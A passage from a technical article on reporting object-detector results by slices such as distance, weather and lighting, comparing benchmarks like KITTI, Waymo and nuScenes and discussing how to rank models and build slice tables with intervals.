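| KITTI (2D boxes) | Easy, moderate and hard, by height in the image, occlusion and truncation | The moderate level alone | No |
| COCO | Small, medium and large objects, with limits at 32² and 96² pixels | AP over all sizes | No |
| LVIS | Rare, common and frequent classes, with 1–10, 11–100 and over 100 training images | AP averaged over all classes | No |
| Waymo (3D boxes) | Two levels by number of lidar points; range bins of 0–35 m, 35–50 m and over 50 m | Level 2, which includes level 1, at all distances | No |
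| nuScenes | A distance limit for each class: 50 m for cars and other large vehicles, 40 m for pedestrians and two-wheelers, 30 m for cones and barriers | One score for everything within the limits | No |
| Argoverse 2 | A single limit of 150 m; papers choose their own bins | One score for everything within the limit | No |
| TruckDrive | 0–50, 50–150 and 150–250 m, plus over 250 m for 2D boxes and depth | The paper sets no ranking rule | No, but a chart shows labels by distance |

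Of the benchmarks in the table, LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs, gives rare cases the most influence on the ranking. In its current version, 337 of the 1,203 classes are rare. The score is an average over classes, so the rare ones carry 28% of the weight, even though few photographs contain them. No benchmark in the table gives distant objects a similar fixed weight.

The names of the slices can also mislead. KITTI's official page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012), requires easy cars to be at least 40 pixels high and fully visible. The moderate and hard levels both require a height of at least 25 pixels and differ only in how much of the car may be hidden or outside the image. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a car 1.5 m tall is 40 pixels high at 27 m and 25 at 43 m. Even the hard level contains almost no cars beyond 43 m.

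COCO groups objects by their size in the image, which depends on both distance and real size. With the 2,000-pixel camera from the background section, the back of a car counts as large within about 34 m and small beyond about 103 m. A traffic cone 70 cm tall and 30 cm wide already counts as small at 29 m. A low score on small objects could therefore come from distant cars or from nearby cones.

### Waymo's two sets of range bins

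Waymo has published two different upper limits for its nearest range bin. The *3D Detection* challenge page sets the limit at 35 m, as does Waymo's *2D Detection*. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, reports results for 0–30 m, 30–50 m and over 50 m, and many later papers do the same.

The difference is large enough to matter. Suppose a detector finds 96% of vehicles within 30 m, 88% of those at 30–35 m and 76% of those at 35–50 m, and vehicles are evenly spread over these distances:

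| | Edge at 30 m | Edge at 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| Near bin | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| Middle bin | 79.0% | 76.0% |

Moving the near bin's outer edge from 30 m to 35 m lowers both the near and middle scores, because the vehicles at 30–35 m are harder than the rest of the near bin but easier than the rest of the middle bin. Medical researchers call this effect the Will Rogers phenomenon. Survival rates can improve at every stage of a cancer merely because doctors reclassify some patients. A paper that compares its own 0–30 m score with another paper's 0–35 m score could report a one-point gain that comes only from the difference in bins.

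### What readers can't recover

Waymo's and KITTI's harder levels include the easier cases. Waymo puts a labelled object in level 1 if it contains more than five lidar points and in level 2 if it contains one to five, or if an annotator marked it as hard. It then computes the level 2 score on both groups together. These are the APs for vehicles that Sun and colleagues reported for PointPillars, with a 3D IoU threshold of 0.7:

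| Distance | Level 1 | Level 2, including level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 81.8 | 80.7 |
| 30–50 m | 55.7 | 50.1 |
| Over 50 m | 31.2 | 23.2 |
| All | 62.2 | 54.5 |

Neither column gives the score on the sparse objects alone, and readers can only work out a minimum for how many there are. If the detector found none of them, adding them to the test would reduce AP in proportion to their share of the objects. The drop from 31.2 to 23.2 therefore means that at least 26% of the vehicles beyond 50 m are sparse. If the share is exactly 26%, the detector found practically none of them, but if it is 40%, the detector found a fair number. Readers could tell these cases apart if the number of objects at each level were reported.

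Distance caps hide even more, because a capped score excludes every object beyond the cap. On nuScenes, a team gets no credit for detecting a pedestrian at 45 m or a traffic cone at 35 m. Some caps are easy to overlook. Waymo's challenge page lists no upper limit for the last bin, but the lidar labels stop at 75 m, so "over 50 m" means 50 to 75 m.

"Far" has no common meaning across benchmarks. The farthest bin starts at 50 m on Waymo, at 100 m in Peri and colleagues' tests on Argoverse 2, and at 150 or 250 m on TruckDrive, depending on the task. Tang and colleagues also used Argoverse 2 but reported 30 m bands, so readers can't compare the two papers' results bin by bin. When a metric is an average of per-case errors, authors could solve this by publishing scores and counts for narrow bins, perhaps 10 m wide, which readers could combine into wider ones. AP can't be combined this way, so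 for detectors they would have to publish the predicted boxes.

Evaluation rules can change over time too. Until April 2017, KITTI's code applied the minimum height to the labelled objects but not to the detector's boxes. A 30-pixel-high box around a real car could therefore count as a false detection at the easy level, which penalised detectors for finding more distant cars. In 2019, KITTI changed how it samples the precision-recall curve. It kept the old leaderboards, but the level names stayed the same, so a paper that compares a new "easy" score with one from 2016 may be comparing two different measures.

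Rankings by a single mean lose information in a more familiar way. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020), in *nuScenes*, tested the lidar detector PointPillars and the camera detector MonoDIS. Their mAPs were almost identical, but they had very different strengths:

| | PointPillars (lidar) | MonoDIS (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Pedestrians | 59.7 | 37.0 |
| Traffic cones | 30.8 | 48.7 |
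| Bicycles | 1.1 | 24.5 |
| Mean of all ten classes | 30.5 | 30.4 |

The official nuScenes ranking uses a broader score. Half of it is mAP, and the other half measures how accurately the detector estimates properties such as an object's position and speed. PointPillars is clearly ahead on the combined score, by 45.3 to 38.4, but readers can't tell from it that PointPillars almost never detects a bicycle correctly.

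Even a score for a single class can hide differences within that class. When Caesar and colleagues kept only boxes on roads and sidewalks, the bicycle AP of PointPillars rose from 1% to 30%. They suggest that the other bicycles are mostly parked and partly hidden. A bicycle on the road matters much more for planning than one leaning against a wall, so the score on this slice is probably more useful than the official class score.

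### Ranking models with slices

If a benchmark publishes slice scores, its organisers still have to decide whether to turn them into a ranking. Suppose three detectors miss the following shares of vehicles, with the same number of false boxes in each slice:

| | Share of test set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 m | 80% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 50–150 m | 15% | 12% | 8% | 14% |
| Over 150 m | 5% | 60% | 45% | 38% |

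Each of the three can win:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle counts equally | 6.4% | 6.7% | 12.0% | A |
| Every slice counts equally | 24.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | B |
| Worst slice | 60% | 45% | 38% | C |
| Exposure and harm, town van | 3.5% | 4.6% | 10.6% | A |
| Exposure and harm, highway truck | 39.8% | 29.8% | 28.0% | C |

The usual average over all vehicles picks A, which misses most of the vehicles beyond 150 m.

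Giving each slice the same weight stops near vehicles from dominating the average, but the result then depends on the number of slices. If the organisers cut the farthest bin in two and each detector had the same miss rate in both halves, C would win with an average miss rate of 25.0% to B's 25.5%, even though the detectors had not changed. Equal weights are sensible only if the list of slices is, so that list needs to be justified.

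Ranking by the worst slice prevents good results elsewhere from hiding a failure, but it ignores every other slice. A detector that missed 37% of vehicles at every distance would beat all three, even though it would be unsafe to use in a vehicle. The worst slice is also often small, so luck affects the ranking more, and the sensor may make good results on that slice impossible.

One way to account for some slices being harder than others is to compare each detector with the best one in each slice, then rank the detectors by their largest gap, smallest first. A's largest gap is 22 points, C's is 8 and B's is 7, so B ranks first. However, adding a new detector can change the order of the existing ones.

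Of the weights discussed here, only those based on exposure and harm connect the ranking to a use. The van in the example encounters 85% of its relevant vehicles within 50 m and the rest at 50–150 m, and all its misses are equally harmful. The truck encounters a quarter of its relevant vehicles in each of the two nearer bins and half in the farthest. Its operator considers a miss beyond 50 m three times as harmful as a nearer one, because short-range radar backs up the detector. Multiplying exposure by harm gives the truck's weights, from nearest bin to farthest, in the ratio 0.25 : 0.75 : 1.5, or 10%, 30% and 60%.

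Such weights are partly guesswork, so it helps to report the weights at which the winner changes. If the weights of the two nearer bins stay in a ratio of 1 to 3, C beats B only when the farthest bin has a weight above 46%. An operator who thinks the right weight is between 30% and 60% can't choose between B and C from these data.

Organisers can also set a minimum standard for each slice and rank only the models that meet it. If a detector had to find at least half of the vehicles in every slice, A would drop out and B would win on the ordinary average. This rule would have excluded the Argoverse 2 detectors that scored well by ignoring everything beyond 100 m. Organisers have to set the standard before they see the results, because otherwise they could change it to choose the winner.

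A benchmark with many kinds of users may work best without a single ranking. Its maintainers can publish the slice scores, let users apply their own weights, and mark a model as inferior only if another is at least as good in every slice and better in at least one. None of the three detectors here is inferior by this rule. This approach works well with a few slices, but with 20, almost every model will be ahead in some slice, if only by luck, so few will be marked inferior.

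### What a slice table should contain

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed making slice results a standard part of a model's documentation. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it works badly. They asked developers to break down results by groups of people, by equipment such as cameras, and by conditions such as lighting. They also asked for results on combinations of these, with confidence intervals where possible.

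Solon Barocas and colleagues introduced the term "disaggregated evaluation" for this kind of analysis in 2021. Herlihy and colleagues point out that Barocas and colleagues drew attention to the many decisions behind such a table, including who takes part, which data they use and what conclusions they draw. Readers can judge these decisions only if the authors state them.

*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) follows much of this advice for language models. It examines ways to test models with fewer computing resources, such as storing a model's weights with only 4 bits each. One of its tests is BBQ, which measures social bias and in which half of the questions don't contain enough information to identify the person asked about. With 4-bit weights, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by 4.45 points overall but by 9.10 points on these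 ambiguous questions, so accuracy on the other half must have stayed about the same. The paper reports the change for each half with an interval calculated by resampling whole groups of related questions. It deliberately doesn't combine the results into a pass or fail, because the acceptable change depends on how the model is used.

The following example does the same for two vehicle detectors. All its numbers are invented. Each score is the percentage of vehicles missed. The last column gives the new detector's score minus the old one's, in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

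| Slice | Rule | Chosen | Vehicles | Scenes | Old | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Every labelled vehicle | Before test | 12,000 | 400 | 7.3 | 7.2 | −0.1 [−0.6, 0.3] |
| Near | Under 50 m | Before test | 8,000 | 390 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 [−1.0, −0.2] |
| Middle | 50–150 m | Before test | 3,200 | 350 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 [−1.0, 1.0] |
| Far | Over 150 m | Before test | 800 | 140 | 40.0 | 44.0 | +4.0 [1.0, 7.0] |
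| Night | Sun over 6° below horizon | Before test | 1,500 | 60 | 12.0 | 11.6 | −0.4 [−1.9, 1.1] |
| Rain | Wipers on | Before test | 900 | 35 | 11.0 | 12.0 | +1.0 [−1.2, 3.2] |
| Tunnels | Vehicle inside a tunnel | After test | 60 | 5 | 20.0 | 35.0 | +15.0, too few scenes for an interval |

A few notes belong under such a table:

- The team made these seven comparisons and no others.
- Each vehicle counts once, in a randomly chosen frame, and the distance is the true distance.
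- The team set each detector's confidence limit on separate data so that both produce one false box per 100 frames.
- The intervals come from resampling whole scenes, with the same draws for both detectors. They don't include training noise, because the team trained each detector once.

The overall scores are practically equal, but the new detector misses 48 fewer near vehicles and 32 more far ones. Both differences remain significant after Holm's correction for the six comparisons that the team chose in advance. The far result gives a truck operator a reason to keep the old detector, while the near result gives a town operator a reason to switch. The rain result is inconclusive because it is compatible with a small gain or a loss of 3 points. The tunnel result justifies only recording more tunnels.

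The rule column is there because short slice names are often ambiguous. In nuScenes, a scene counts as rainy if there are drops on the windshield, whether or not rain is falling. Caesar and colleagues mention this as one reason their three detectors did only slightly worse in "rain" than on the whole validation set, with changes in mAP ranging from a 3% gain to a 10% loss.

The number of objects in each class matters just as much. At night, the same detectors lost 36% to 58% of their mAP. Poor light is an obvious explanation, especially for the two that use cameras, but a few rare classes with hardly any examples could also account for part of the drop, because mAP weights every class equally. The night scenes contain very few objects, and the results table doesn't list how many belong to each class.

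Authors should count distinct objects and scenes as well as boxes. Waymo's dataset has 67,000 3D boxes around cyclists but only 620 distinct cyclists, an average of 108 boxes each. The number of drives is also useful. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 1,000 nuScenes scenes come from 83 recording logs, or about 12 scenes per log.

### Objections to publishing slices

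Reporting more slices gives teams more results to choose from, so a team whose detector is no better overall could advertise the one slice where it does well. Listing every slice examined makes this easier to spot, but readers have to trust that the list is complete. It is safer for the benchmark's organisers to choose the slices and compute all the scores, as they already do with hidden test labels.

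Teams also learn more about the hidden test set from slice scores, so they can more easily tune a model to it. Waymo limits each team to three test submissions every 30 days. Organisers worried about tuning could return only the overall score during a competition and publish the slice scores afterwards.

Reporting slices has a real drawback, because small slices give noisy scores and some readers will ignore the intervals. Waymo's validation set has 202 scenes, of which 23 are at night and 19 at dawn, so a night score for one of its three cities would rest on very few recordings. In the most extreme of their six settings, El Kady and colleagues scored the same model on several overlapping subsets drawn from 1,998 questions. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.8 points when they kept half the questions and 2.9 points when they kept about an eighth.

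But leaving out small slices can also hide problems. Herlihy and colleagues note that evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", and may then overlook harm to them. A driving benchmark that omits tunnels because it has only five tunnel scenes gives the impression that tunnels are no problem. Printing "5 scenes, no interval" takes one line and shows readers that performance in tunnels is unknown.

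The loss of a clear winner bothers people who run competitions, and with some reason. Prizes need a winner, and a single target helps teams to concentrate on the same problem. But the winner is often less clear than the ranking suggests. Among roughly the top 100 entries for cars on KITTI's 2D leaderboard in March 2026, each level had a different leader:

| | Official rank | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
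|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViKIENet | 1 | 98.63 | 98.06 | 93.21 |
| UDeerPEP | 5 | 98.42 | 97.57 | 95.08 |
| LumiNet | 12 | 99.23 | 96.27 | 88.94 |

ViKIENet is first on KITTI because the benchmark ranks entries by their scores at the moderate level. cvlibs lists the hard scores only for reference, since people failed to recognise about 2% of the labelled boxes at that level. That is a fair reason for caution, but UDeerPEP leads ViKIENet by 1.9 points on the hard level, while ViKIENet's lead over the second-placed entry on the moderate level is only 0.2 points. Organisers can keep an official rule for awarding the prize and still publish the score for each slice, with uncertainty intervals that show which entries are effectively tied.

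The cost of slice labels varies a lot. Distance needs no extra labels wherever 3D boxes exist, and the sun's height can be calculated from the time and place of the recording. Weather and tunnels usually need only one label per scene. Waymo's validation set has 202 scenes of 20 seconds each, so a person could watch them all in 67 minutes, which is very little work compared with labeling the dataset's 3D boxes, of which there are about 12 million. Labels for each object, such as how much of it is hidden, cost far more.

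Finding enough examples of rare conditions is usually the larger expense. The nuScenes team addressed this with nuImages, a separate set of 93,000 labelled images from nearly 500 logs. Fong and colleagues explain that they drew varied images from many drives because labelling the existing nuScenes images would have produced many near-duplicates. They chose about 75% of the images for difficulty, focusing on rare classes and on conditions such as snow and night, and sampled the rest uniformly.

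A test set built this way could provide a fair overall score from the uniform part and much larger rare slices from the rest. But an object detector's own uncertainty helped determine which images counted as difficult, which would put that detector at a disadvantage (see "Choosing and finding the slices"). Selecting images by recorded properties such as snow or darkness would be better for comparing models.
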